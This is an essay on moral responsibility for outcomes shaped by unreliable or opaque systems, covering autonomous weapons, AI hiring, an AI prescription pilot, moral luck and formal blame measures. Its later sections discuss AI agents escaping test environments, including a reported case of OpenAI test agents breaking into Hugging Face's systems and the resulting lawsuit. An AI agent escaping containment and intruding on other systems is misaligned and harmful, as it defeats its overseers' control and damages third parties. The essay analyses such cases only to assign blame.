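Matthias and Sparrow argued that the unpredictability of learning machines can free their users from blame. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects this conclusion for military commanders. He denies the responsibility-gap argument's assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He also suggests, more generally, that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

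It is easier to control whether harm occurs than which harm occurs. Suppose a commander can launch a weapon that will almost certainly destroy enemy vehicles, though he cannot say which ones. He controls whether there is an attack, just as the driver controls where she ends up without choosing the roads. But suppose the weapon occasionally fires on soldiers who have surrendered, as in Sparrow's example. The commander's only dependable way to prevent this is never to launch, so he cannot dependably both fight the battle and spare every prisoner. His responsibility for the prisoners' deaths then depends partly on whether the risk was low enough to take, and not only on what he controlled.

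Some recent writing on military AI treats predictability as the main issue. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence study centre, points out that fear, memory and time pressure have always made human decisions in war opaque. AI systems may make it easier to hold commanders to account, because they can record the information they used and the options they rejected. According to the chapter, the ethical problem is weapons whose behaviour is not predictable enough. Seumas Miller thinks that even unpredictable, self-learning weapons could be acceptable under some restricted conditions. A plausible restriction would be to use them only where everyone they might hit is a legitimate target.

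Other philosophers have tried to say what makes control by humans "meaningful", a term that also comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on a theory by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that sets two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature in this sense, because it moves when the temperature changes and stays put when only the humidity does.
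- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or interacts with the system must have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. (This is a separate idea from tracing blame to an earlier choice.)

Tracking requires more than a good success rate. A weapon might spare prisoners because they are sitting still. In a camp where every prisoner sits still, it would make no mistakes, but it would be tracking stillness rather than surrender, and it would fire on the first prisoner who stood up. A long record from that camp would give a commander false confidence, much as Watson's American record could have misled a Danish hospital.

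The tracing condition requires some of the understanding that the appeal to reliability was meant to make unnecessary, but it does not require the user to have that understanding. An engineer who understands the weapon could satisfy the condition while the commander knows very little, so satisfying it does not necessarily make the commander responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

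They apply their proposals to an employer that uses AI to score video interviews. The system scores candidates on their faces, words and tone of voice, and was trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer hopes it will make the workforce more diverse, but nobody explains the scores to the employer or the candidates. A system trained this way might favour people who resemble the existing staff. It could then pick competent employees very reliably while working against the employer's diversity goal, and the employer might not notice for years.

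### Acting through another person

Commanders gave orders to people long before they had autonomous weapons, and people are opaque too. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, compares two ways of bringing about a murder. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one case, he shoots Mouzone himself, knowing the shot has an 80 percent chance of killing him. In the other, he truthfully tells a notorious robber called Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will respond by killing Mouzone. Omar freely decides to do it.

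Anglo-American criminal law would not convict Stringer of murder in the second case, because Omar's free choice breaks the connection between Stringer's act and the death. Blomberg argues that, morally, Stringer is still fully to blame for the killing in both cases. Each time, Stringer does something under his direct control, moving either a finger or his lips. He intends and foresees that Mouzone will die as a result, and Mouzone dies in the way he foresaw. Omar is also fully to blame, but this doesn't reduce Stringer's blame, since two people can each be fully to blame for one killing.

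Stringer only needs to know what Omar is likely to do with the news, not how Omar's mind works. Vaassen's applicants lack that kind of knowledge about what is likely to happen. If a human being's free choice to kill doesn't reduce Stringer's blame for the death, it is hard to see why a machine's involvement should. This counts against Sparrow's view that a weapon's own choices can make it unfair to blame the officer who sent it.

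However, Blomberg's main argument covers only what the first person intends, and Sparrow's officer did not intend to kill prisoners. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently causes another person's wrongdoing is also responsible for it, but not fully to blame. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes ignores surrender would probably fall into this category.

The example also does not show that reliability matters, because the chance of success is 80 percent in both cases. Reliability is not among Blomberg's conditions for responsibility. The two cases may still differ in robustness, since the second death depends on another person's choice, and Woodward treats causes that work through other people's choices as especially sensitive. Anyone who thinks responsibility depends on robustness may therefore have to say that Stringer is less responsible when he works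 through Omar. Blomberg's verdict seems more natural, because Stringer's plan is just as much his own when it includes Omar.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

In some settings, a record of reliability is beginning to replace human review of each case. Deseret News (2026) reported in January that Utah had approved a 12-month pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctors check the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes different stages, in which a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system prescribes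 alone and reviewers sample about 10 percent of prescriptions.

At launch, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases over the pilot's first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The 91 percent figure is lower than the launch claim, but it measures something different. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

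If that rate held once doctors stopped checking every case, about 9 in every 100 renewals would go to patients whose doctor would have objected. Some of the objections may be minor, and the doctors may sometimes be wrong. Dangerous errors are harder to measure because they are rare. Even if 250 checked renewals contain none, that result rules out only rates above about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A rate of 1.2 percent would mean about 120 dangerous errors in 10,000 renewals.

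The move from checking to sampling also changes who is responsible. A doctor who approves a renewal during the first stage makes a decision about a particular patient. Once the system prescribes alone, no doctor decides about most patients, and responsibility for a bad renewal has to rest mainly on the company's and the state's earlier judgement that the record was good enough. They may be to blame for errors they could not have foreseen individually if they stopped the checks too early, but they have much the same excuse as Herbert if the evidence was strong.

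### When the system does most of the work

A good tool usually seems to make its user more responsible for the result. An archer with a true bow deserves more credit for hitting the target than one whose bow shoots at random. But a sufficiently good tool can also leave its user with very little to do. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate what share of the variation in a system's results comes from the human and not from the automation. When a system makes a recommendation and a person takes the final decision, the formula is:

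Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken, Y is the system's recommendation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the recommendation. If the person always follows the system, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the recommendation makes no difference to the decision, all the uncertainty remains and the share is 1.

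Suppose that half of Herbert's candidates are suitable. He knows for certain whether a candidate is suitable in half of all cases. In the rest he has no idea and follows the system. He therefore overrules the system only when it is wrong about a candidate whose suitability he knows. If its mistakes are spread evenly, the numbers are as follows.

| How often the system is right | How often Herbert overrules it | How often the final decision is right | Herbert's share |
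|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | 85% | 61% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5% |

Herbert is just as well informed in every row and always has the final say. Yet as the system improves, his decisions become more reliable and his own contribution nearly disappears. Douer and Meyer prove that, under their assumptions, the human share always falls as the automation gets better at telling cases apart. In an example with an autonomous weapon, that share drops below 20 percent once the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling cases apart, even though the operator can override it.

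An operator's share in determining the outcome can even be zero. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and signals that a full tank is empty. An alert is correct 99.975 percent of the time, while operators think they can correctly tell from memory whether a tank is empty about 90 percent of the time. So even when an operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty in about 99.8 percent of cases. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels and a ruined tank 5,040, so the operator should always obey the alert. The sensor determines everything he does, so his share is zero. When the researchers described a case in which an operator had obeyed a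 false alert, the dairy's managers still held him responsible for the spoiled milk.

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, and their measure alone would be a poor guide to moral responsibility. Someone who ignored the system and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1. The calculation also holds the person's aims fixed. A share of zero means that the dairy operator, given that he wants to do his job well, adds nothing to what the sensor already provides. He could still ruin a tank deliberately or refuse to flush any tank, so what happens to the milk still depends on his intentions, which is the dependence that step 1 is about.

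That seems to matter for credit. On an ordinary day the operator's intention to keep production running almost always succeeds, so step 1 gives no reason to deny him credit. But any sensible person in his place would have got the same result by pressing the same button. The gifted linguist whom GOV-1 would have hired anyway was in a similar position. So a more reliable result need not make the person who produces it more responsible, and may leave them less to take credit for.

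The human share rises when the operator's priorities differ from those of the system's designers. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the automation is three times as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and the operator's share is below 10 percent. The share rises to between 40 and 50 percent if she weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the designers, for instance because she is much more afraid of hitting civilians. The system may be very reliable for the designers' goal but less so for hers, so she has reason to rely on it less.

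A large share does not imply blame either. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, extend their approach to single past events. In their example, a system warns of a problem, but the user has strong evidence that there isn't one. Together, the warning and her evidence put the chance of a real problem at 8 percent, so she ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. By their measure, she supplied 79 percent of the information behind the decision, but she has a good excuse because it was the best decision available.

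The measure fits people like the dairy operator, whose employers assigned them to a machine they did not choose. It fits less well when someone picks the machine and sets its goal. A commander who launches an accurate weapon may have no share in its individual targeting decisions, but there would be no attack without his order, and he remains as responsible as ever for the decision to launch.

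## The view that responsibility does not depend on a reliable link

An assassin fires at a politician from so far away that only one such shot in a hundred would hit, and the politician dies. Another assassin, with the same motive, fires from across a room, where 99 shots in a hundred would hit, and her victim dies too. On a strict reading of step 1 of Vaassen's argument, which requires a reliable link, the distant assassin is not responsible for the death. On the graded reading, she is much less responsible than the other assassin. But the distant assassin wanted the politician dead, took the best shot she could get, and hit what she aimed at.

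Usher would have to accept that the distant assassin is less responsible, since he thinks the same of the killer who relied on the jungle. The long shot is a better test of the idea than the jungle case because both assassins act directly and, if we suppose that guards kept the distant one from coming any closer, neither means to give the victim a chance. If the distant assassin seems just as much to blame for the death as the other, then poor odds alone do not reduce blame for an intended harm.

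A defender of step 1 can rightly point out that she is still fully to blame for trying to kill. But this means that the politician's family would be mistaken to blame her for the death itself.

### Poor odds and strange routes

The case for step 1 began with people like Jones, whose missed shot startled the pigs that trampled his victim. Jones's success was unlikely, and it happened in a way he had not planned. In *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, Bernstein discusses a similar case in which the missed shot startles a cassowary, which fatally mauls the victim. She compares the gunman with a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian while another driver, equally drunk, gets home safely. We hold the driver who kills fully responsible for the death, although only chance separates her from the other driver. Yet we do not hold the gunman fully responsible for the mauling. Luck seems to reduce responsibility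 when it affects how a death occurs, but not when it affects whether one occurs.

The distant assassin was lucky only in whether she hit her target. If Bernstein has described the pattern correctly, cases like Jones's show that responsibility requires an outcome to come about roughly as planned, but they do not support requiring that the outcome was likely.

Bernstein doubts that anyone can say exactly how far events can depart from a plan before the agent becomes less responsible. A gunman whose bullet ricochets off a rock and kills the intended victim still seems responsible. But suppose Becky shoots at a man and misses, and the noise wakes a rival assassin, who shoots the man. He dies of a gunshot, as Becky intended, yet she seems less responsible for his death. Bernstein also finds no good explanation of why one kind of luck should affect responsibility and the other should not.

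A theory based on reliability would at least treat both kinds alike, but it would also make the drunk driver less responsible for the pedestrian's death, because most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone. Bernstein considers that conclusion unacceptable.

### Luck in results

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this kind of luck a standard philosophical problem in the 1970s. Many people believe that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet they tend to blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet missed because the victim tripped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Nagel used the term "moral luck" for cases where we judge people for an important aspect of their action even though it depends on factors beyond their control.

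In a passage reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Williams describes the opposing view that intentions matter morally and actual changes in the world do not. His best-known example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, hits a child who runs into the road. Williams thought it reasonable for the driver to feel a special kind of regret, "agent regret", about what he had done.

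Some philosophers deny that results affect blame. Ferrante (2010), in *Recasting the Problem of Resultant Luck*, defends what he calls the orthodox view, that an assassin who succeeds deserves no more blame than one who tries equally hard and fails. In Michael Zimmerman's version, the successful assassin is responsible for more things, including a death, but not to a higher degree.

Others think results do affect blame. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish compared the lighter sentence for attempted murder to a rule that halved the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon. Katz (2000), in *Why the Successful Assassin is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, replies that luck affects every earlier stage of a crime too. It influences whether someone grows up hating violence, whether they ever face temptation, and whether a sneezing fit interrupts them at the moment of decision. People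 who object to luck in results let luck at these earlier stages affect blame, so they need to explain why only results are different.

Katz also considers praise, using the example of Frederick Banting, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin although one critic called his experiments wrongly conceived, conducted and interpreted. Few people think that a more careful scientist who failed to find insulin deserved the prize more. Katz concedes that luck may affect praise and blame differently, but the example is still a problem for step 1, because badly planned experiments do not reliably lead to discoveries. A defender of step 1 could reply that the prize reflects the discovery's value, and that Banting deserves less personal credit than the prize suggests.

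Both sides of this debate treat the two assassins alike, whether or not they count results, because the assassins had the same intentions, made the same efforts, and each caused the death she intended. Step 1 needs a position in between, on which results affect blame, but less so when they were unlikely. That position is coherent, and it will appeal to anyone who thinks that blame should depend on control and that control comes in degrees, as it does for Shepherd's darts players. But it implies that the distant assassin is less to blame for the death.

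### Taking the rough with the smooth

In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) argues that responsibility does not depend on reliable success. He holds that people are responsible for what they do even when they did not intend it and are not to blame. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger has still tripped them, and owes them an apology and help getting up. A competent motorist who sets out from Oxford for Glasgow will probably arrive, but the result also depends on the roads, other drivers and luck, so every action is partly a gamble. Honoré thinks that people who take credit when their gambles succeed must also accept discredit when they fail.

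He also thinks that people's sense of who they are depends on accepting what they have done. The Czech dissident Václav Havel wrote to a prosecutor from detention to ask for his release, wording the request in a way he thought was clever. The authorities released him and used the letter to discredit him. Havel blamed the circumstances for years before he accepted the letter as his own mistake.

Honoré holds that responsibility does not come in degrees, so it cannot fall as reliability falls. Blame, in his view, comes in degrees and depends on a person's general capacity to control their behaviour. He describes capacity in terms similar to reliability: a person who can do something "will in general succeed in doing it if they try". Someone who has often jumped a six-foot ditch has the capacity to jump it, even if they fall in today. But the capacity that matters for blame is the ability to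 reason and follow norms. The distant assassin has this capacity because she can generally refrain from shooting at people, even though she cannot generally hit a target at that range.

This fits the version of step 1 that dealt with Herbert's indifference, where blame for a harm depends on how reliably a person could have avoided it. The assassin could easily have avoided killing the politician by not firing, and Dorfman could have avoided killing his wife by not poisoning her. An applicant who had no idea what GOV-1 rewards could not reliably have avoided rejection. So under this version, the assassin and Dorfman are fully to blame, but the applicant is still excused.

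The same test does not work for credit. A lottery winner could easily have avoided winning by not buying a ticket, but deserves no credit for the win. Credit seems to require that the person could reliably have achieved the good result, so a defender of the view would have to explain why credit and blame need different tests.

Opacity also has some importance in Honoré's account. He models a rational agent as someone who knows, or can find out, their circumstances and options. GOV-1's applicants can reason, but the system withholds information they need to reason well about their careers.

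### Care and ignorance

Another group of theories, going back to P. F. Strawson, bases blame on quality of will. Gunnar Björnsson, one of the two philosophers behind the Explanation Hypothesis, later combined that hypothesis with this approach. In *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility*, Björnsson (2017) proposes that people deserve moral blame or credit for an outcome when the quality of their will explains it in a normal way. On this proposal, the outcome need not have been likely, and the person need not have been aware of what might happen. In *Due Regard*, a set of notes for a talk, Björnsson (2022) rejects the idea that quality of will is just the principle a person acts on, because people can also be at fault for never forming an intention to help.

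Ignorance can still excuse people on this account, as it excused the police officer who did not notice a robbery behind her. Björnsson argues that ignorance is no excuse if, and only if, the person should have known better and can be blamed for not knowing.

Suppose two officials each approve a discriminatory recommendation from an opaque hiring system. One had asked the supplier about bias and received a convincing lie. The other had a report on his desk showing that the system was biased, but hadn't bothered to open it. Neither can tell which recommendations are discriminatory when he approves them, so the two score the same on a simple measure of reliability. On the quality-of-will view, only the first has an excuse, because the second acted out of carelessness.

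Poor odds can also matter, but for a different reason than in step 1. Everyone who drives knows that they might kill somebody. A careful driver who kills someone has an excuse, partly because the risk was so small that the driver could take it and still care about other people. The distant assassin has no such excuse, because she fired hoping that the unlikely shot would kill. This may explain why low odds often seem to reduce responsibility, even if responsibility does not depend on a reliable link.

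A GOV-1 applicant who prepared for the wrong thing is also excused under the quality-of-will view, because secrecy, not carelessness, caused the mistake. The view is less useful for judging credit. Ana knew that GOV-1 rewards languages and Ben guessed, but they worked equally hard and showed equal concern for other people. Getting a job is seldom a moral achievement, so there is little reason for a theory of moral credit to distinguish between them.

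### Harms that no single person controlled

Vaassen cites Björnsson and Persson in support of step 1, but some of Björnsson's other work fits badly with that step. *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control* (Björnsson 2010) describes three boat owners, Alice, Bill and Cecil, who each pour leftover solvent into a lake. Each knows that it might harm wildlife, and none knows about the others. The solvent kills all the fish. One person's solvent would not have been enough, but any two people's would, so none of the three could have saved the fish by keeping their own solvent out of the lake. Yet nearly everyone Björnsson asked thought that the three were morally responsible for the fish's death.

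He thinks this remains true even if the third dose slightly slowed the process and made the fish less certain to die. Each person's solvent would then have made the outcome a little less likely, given what the others did.

The same thing can happen when people do nothing. Three walkers, each believing they are alone in the woods, ignore cries for help from a woman clinging to a ledge in an old well. Any two of them could have pulled her out, but one alone could not. They seem jointly responsible for the failure to save her, because she would have lived if they had cared more. If one of them had been wearing headphones and heard nothing, he would not share the responsibility.

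If step 1 applies to each person separately, it excuses Alice, since the fish would have died whether or not she meant to protect them. A defender can fairly reply that step 1 applies to the group, because the fish would have lived if Alice, Bill and Cecil had all meant to protect them. Björnsson describes the responsibility as essentially joint and gives a contrasting case involving only one person. Adam pours solvent into a lake where poison from the mud would have killed the fish anyway. He is to blame for being reckless, but most people hesitate to hold him responsible for the dead fish, and step 1 implies that he isn't. A defender who applies step 1 to the group then has to give up the claim that every responsible person needs a reliable link of their own.

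That change matters for organisations that build AI. Suppose three engineers each skip a safety check out of laziness, and a fault later hurts someone. Any two of the checks would have revealed the fault, but one would not, so none of the engineers could have prevented the injury alone. Baum and colleagues worried that there might be no single developer whose mistake led to April's rejection. Björnsson's account does not require one, provided a shared lack of care explains the harm. If the engineers were careful and missed the fault anyway, they still have an excuse.

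### Judging a choice by what it was likely to do

Some computer scientists have tried to define blame mathematically. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what they could have done instead. For an action *a*, an alternative *a′* and a bad outcome φ, they first calculate how much more likely the action made the outcome:

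δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the person more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action to the person who takes it, and N is a number larger than any of these costs. A larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score among them.

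In their example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it cannot save five of them, but it lowers the sixth person's chance of dying from 100 to 20 percent. If the cost of pulling the lever is 0, a bystander who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. If pulling the lever would injure the bystander, at a cost of 10, and N is 40, the blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × (40 − 10)/40 = 0.6.

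A person's blame can depend on probabilities they did not have in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a lazy doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about patients with heart conditions. They judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warning, so his carelessness does not reduce his blame.

This measure uses the odds at the moment of choice, so an assassin who hits gets the same score as one who misses from the same distance. A few cases show that the odds matter a great deal. The figures for applicants come from the earlier example, where the right preparation raises the chance of a GOV-1 job from 5 to 60 percent, and they exclude the cost of preparing.

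| Person and bad outcome | Chance of the outcome, given what they did | Chance with the best alternative | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant assassin, death | 1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Close assassin, death | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Idle applicant who knows the criteria, rejection | 95% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Idle applicant who can only guess, rejection | 95% | 89.5% | 0.055 |

The applicants' scores support Vaassen's conclusion. Opacity cuts the idle applicant's blame for being rejected to a tenth, because someone who can only guess has less reason to expect that effort will help. The calculation does not depend on the claim that responsibility requires a reliable link, so the conclusion might be true even if step 1 is false.

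The assassins' scores are harder to accept. If this measure makes the distant assassin nearly blameless for the death, it has the same problem as step 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, which could restore some of her blame. They also point out that if every fisherman in a village rightly expects the others to overfish, each can have a very low score for the collapse of the fish stocks, although the fishermen as a group could easily have prevented it. The individual scores may add up to much less than the blame the group deserves.

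*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) formally defines responsibility with two conditions. The action must cause the outcome, and the person must have been aware, in some form, of its possible moral consequences. Beckers's causal condition builds on the necessary-element test that Porter and colleagues use for causal responsibility. The distant assassin meets both conditions, while an assassin who misses fails the first. A small chance of success is therefore not an excuse in itself, but it could still affect the degree of responsibility, which Beckers also defines.

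### Would unreliability become an excuse?

If people are less responsible when they have less control, they may have a reason to keep their control poor. Suppose two companies test AI agents that sometimes try to escape from the test environment. One company's monitoring stops 95 of every 100 attempts, while the other company spends less on monitoring and stops only 30. An agent eventually escapes from each company and does the same damage. Step 1 implies that the second company is less responsible for the damage, because its intention to contain its agents succeeds less often, and that it could reduce its responsibility further by cancelling the monitoring. Step 1 also implies that a developer who builds a less dependable system is less to blame for the harm it does.

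The usual reply, known as tracing, bases blame on an earlier decision. The second company had little control when its agent escaped, but it had plenty when it decided how much to spend on monitoring. If it could have foreseen that poor monitoring would lead to escapes, it is to blame for the damage because of that decision. Courts follow similar reasoning in negligence cases when they ask whether someone took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Greenberg explains in *What Does It Say About Me* that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz both based responsibility for negligence on people's capacities. A company that could have monitored its agents properly had that capacity and did not use it.

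Tracing works only if the earlier choice meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected that it often does not, because people frequently could not have foreseen the results of their choice when they made it. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe argues that the problem is smaller when we look closely at what the epistemic condition requires. As with April and the developers, much depends on how detailed the foresight must be. A company that skimps on monitoring can foresee that some agent may escape and do damage, but can hardly foresee which computers the agent will enter.

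The reply must also specify whether blame requires that the company actually foresaw the harm or only that it could have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* draws this distinction. Requiring actual foresight would bring back the original problem, since a company that never studied the risks would be safer from blame than one that did. The reply should therefore require only that the company could have foreseen the harm.

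Sometimes there is no earlier fault to trace responsibility back to. Suppose the best possible monitoring stops only 30 attempts in 100. If the test was important enough to run anyway, the company may deserve an excuse. If it was not, the company was at fault for running it, which it could have avoided as easily as the assassin could have avoided firing.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has called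 the attack a "warning shot" and said that "no human directed" the agents' actions.

Without tracing, step 1 would imply that the weaker OpenAI's safeguards were, the less responsible it was, because the company meant to contain its agents and failed. But the state's allegation concerns an earlier choice about how to run the tests, which people at OpenAI did direct, so the fact that nobody told the agents to attack does not rebut it.

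Whether tracing succeeds depends on what OpenAI could have known beforehand. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have known about, before the Hugging Face attack support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI and outside researchers discovered some incidents afterwards.

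According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state also says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and that it missed or ignored signs of its agents' escape before the attack. The warnings show that the company could foresee this general kind of harm. If the state can prove there were such signs, they would show that OpenAI could have foreseen something much closer to what happened.

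The state must also show that OpenAI could have done better. NPR reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That suggests better control was available. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had since strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A problem that every lab has may be hard to prevent, which would help OpenAI's defence, but a well-known problem is also easier to foresee.

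No court has ruled on the case, and a ruling would not settle who is morally to blame. According to IBTimes UK, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, and argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court could agree without deciding whether anyone at OpenAI showed too little care for others. Even if the company deserves blame, establishing which of its people do would require more evidence.

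### Owing compensation without being to blame

People can owe something for a harm without being to blame for it. In Honoré's example, parents should pay for a neighbour's window that their children broke, even if the parents did nothing wrong. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, defends a kind of responsibility that does not necessarily justify praise or blame. He is more interested in how a person who has caused harm ought to act because of it than in how others should treat that person.

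The European Union's 2024 revised Product Liability Directive makes a similar separation in law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it was not negligent. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal connection between them.

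An opaque system can make that proof almost impossible, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If proving the defect, the causal connection or both is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, a court must also presume what the injured person cannot fully prove, as long as they show that it is at least likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

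Opacity therefore makes compensation easier to obtain than it would be under the ordinary burden of proof, whereas Vaassen argues that it reduces responsibility. The two are compatible, because a manufacturer that pays under the directive need not have done anything blameworthy. The directive still keeps part of the epistemic condition, since a manufacturer generally does not have to pay if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

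The directive covers only some of the harms that opaque systems cause. Individuals can claim when a defective AI system causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files, but companies such as Hugging Face cannot claim for their own losses. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves, so April could not use the directive to claim for the job she lost to a biased ranking.

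## Whether people's judgments of responsibility follow reliability

The dispute over step 1, the claim that responsibility requires a reliable link from intention to outcome, often depends on judgments about particular cases. Usher judges that the killer who relied on the jungle is less responsible than the one who fired a gun. Opponents of step 1 reply that the distant assassin seems as much to blame as the close one. Psychologists have asked people with no theory to defend about similar cases. These people's answers support step 1 for successes, but fit it less well for failures and deliberate harm.

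### Darts, free kicks and an exam

*Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on whether people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when the action would still have produced it in other circumstances. Usher and Woodward, whose theories the experiments test, co-wrote the paper.

In the first experiment, 102 people watched clips of a player throwing a dart. Where the dart landed determined whether a computer rolled one, two or three dice, and the player won if the dice added up to at least six. The chance of winning was about 17 percent with one die, 72 percent with two and 95 percent with three. Half the participants rated how responsible the player was for the result, and the other half rated how much the player had caused it. Both groups gave higher ratings to players who won after earning more dice.

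To check whether participants were simply rewarding good aim, the researchers used a board with six rings, two for each number of dice. Landing in the better ring of a pair did not affect the ratings, and neither did the final dice score.

More dice made a win both more likely and less dependent on a lucky roll, so this experiment cannot separate the success rate from robustness. The second experiment separated them by using football free kicks. Two players curved the ball around a wall of defenders. Two others shot straight at the wall and scored only if the defenders happened to move out of the way. In each pair, one player scored from about a third of free kicks and the other from about two thirds. Participants watched each player score and rated how "responsible and praiseworthy" the player was for the goal.

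| How participants learned the success rates | Participants | Higher ratings for curved kicks? | Higher ratings for better scorers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By watching six earlier kicks | 22 | Yes (p = 0.002) | Yes (p = 0.001) |
| By reading them | 20 | Marginal (p = 0.095) | Yes (p = 0.020) |
| By reading them, in a repeat with more people | 46 | Yes (p = 0.045) | Yes (p = 0.006) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the success rate mattered every time, but the evidence for robustness was weaker when participants read the success rates. A curved free kick also looks harder, so some participants may have been praising skill.

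The third experiment was meant to remove skill from the comparison. Twenty students at Tel Aviv University read about equally able candidates for a job at Google who had to pass an exam on either algorithms or cryptography, without knowing in advance which it would be. Without special preparation, they had a 30 percent chance of passing, and studying raised that chance as follows.

| Preparation | Chance of passing if a studied topic comes up | Chance if the other topic comes up | Average |
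|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, both topics | 50% | – | 50% |
| Three days, one topic | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Five days, both topics | 60% | – | 60% |
| Five days, one topic | 90% | 30% | 60% |

On the morning of the exam, a computer chose cryptography as the topic. The students gave candidates who passed after preparing for both topics an average responsibility rating of 69.8 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for those who passed after studying only cryptography. Longer study also raised the ratings, from 55.3 for three days to 67.3 for five.

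The students then judged the candidates again, in a version where the head of recruitment overruled the computer and picked cryptography. They now rated successful candidates less responsible overall. The researchers had expected the drop to be largest for candidates who had gambled on one topic. It was somewhat larger for them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A fourth experiment, with 60 students, repeated the exam story. Half the students rated how responsible each candidate was, and the other half rated how far studying had caused the result. The first group again rated successful candidates as more responsible if they had prepared for both topics. But the second group rated studying as more of a cause for candidates who had studied only cryptography (76.4) than for those who had studied both topics (63.6). Grinfeld and colleagues explain that people judging causation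 use their knowledge that cryptography came up, while people judging responsibility take the candidate's point of view before the exam, when studying one topic was a gamble. Once cryptography came up, three days on cryptography alone gave a 70 percent chance of passing, against 50 percent for three days on both topics.

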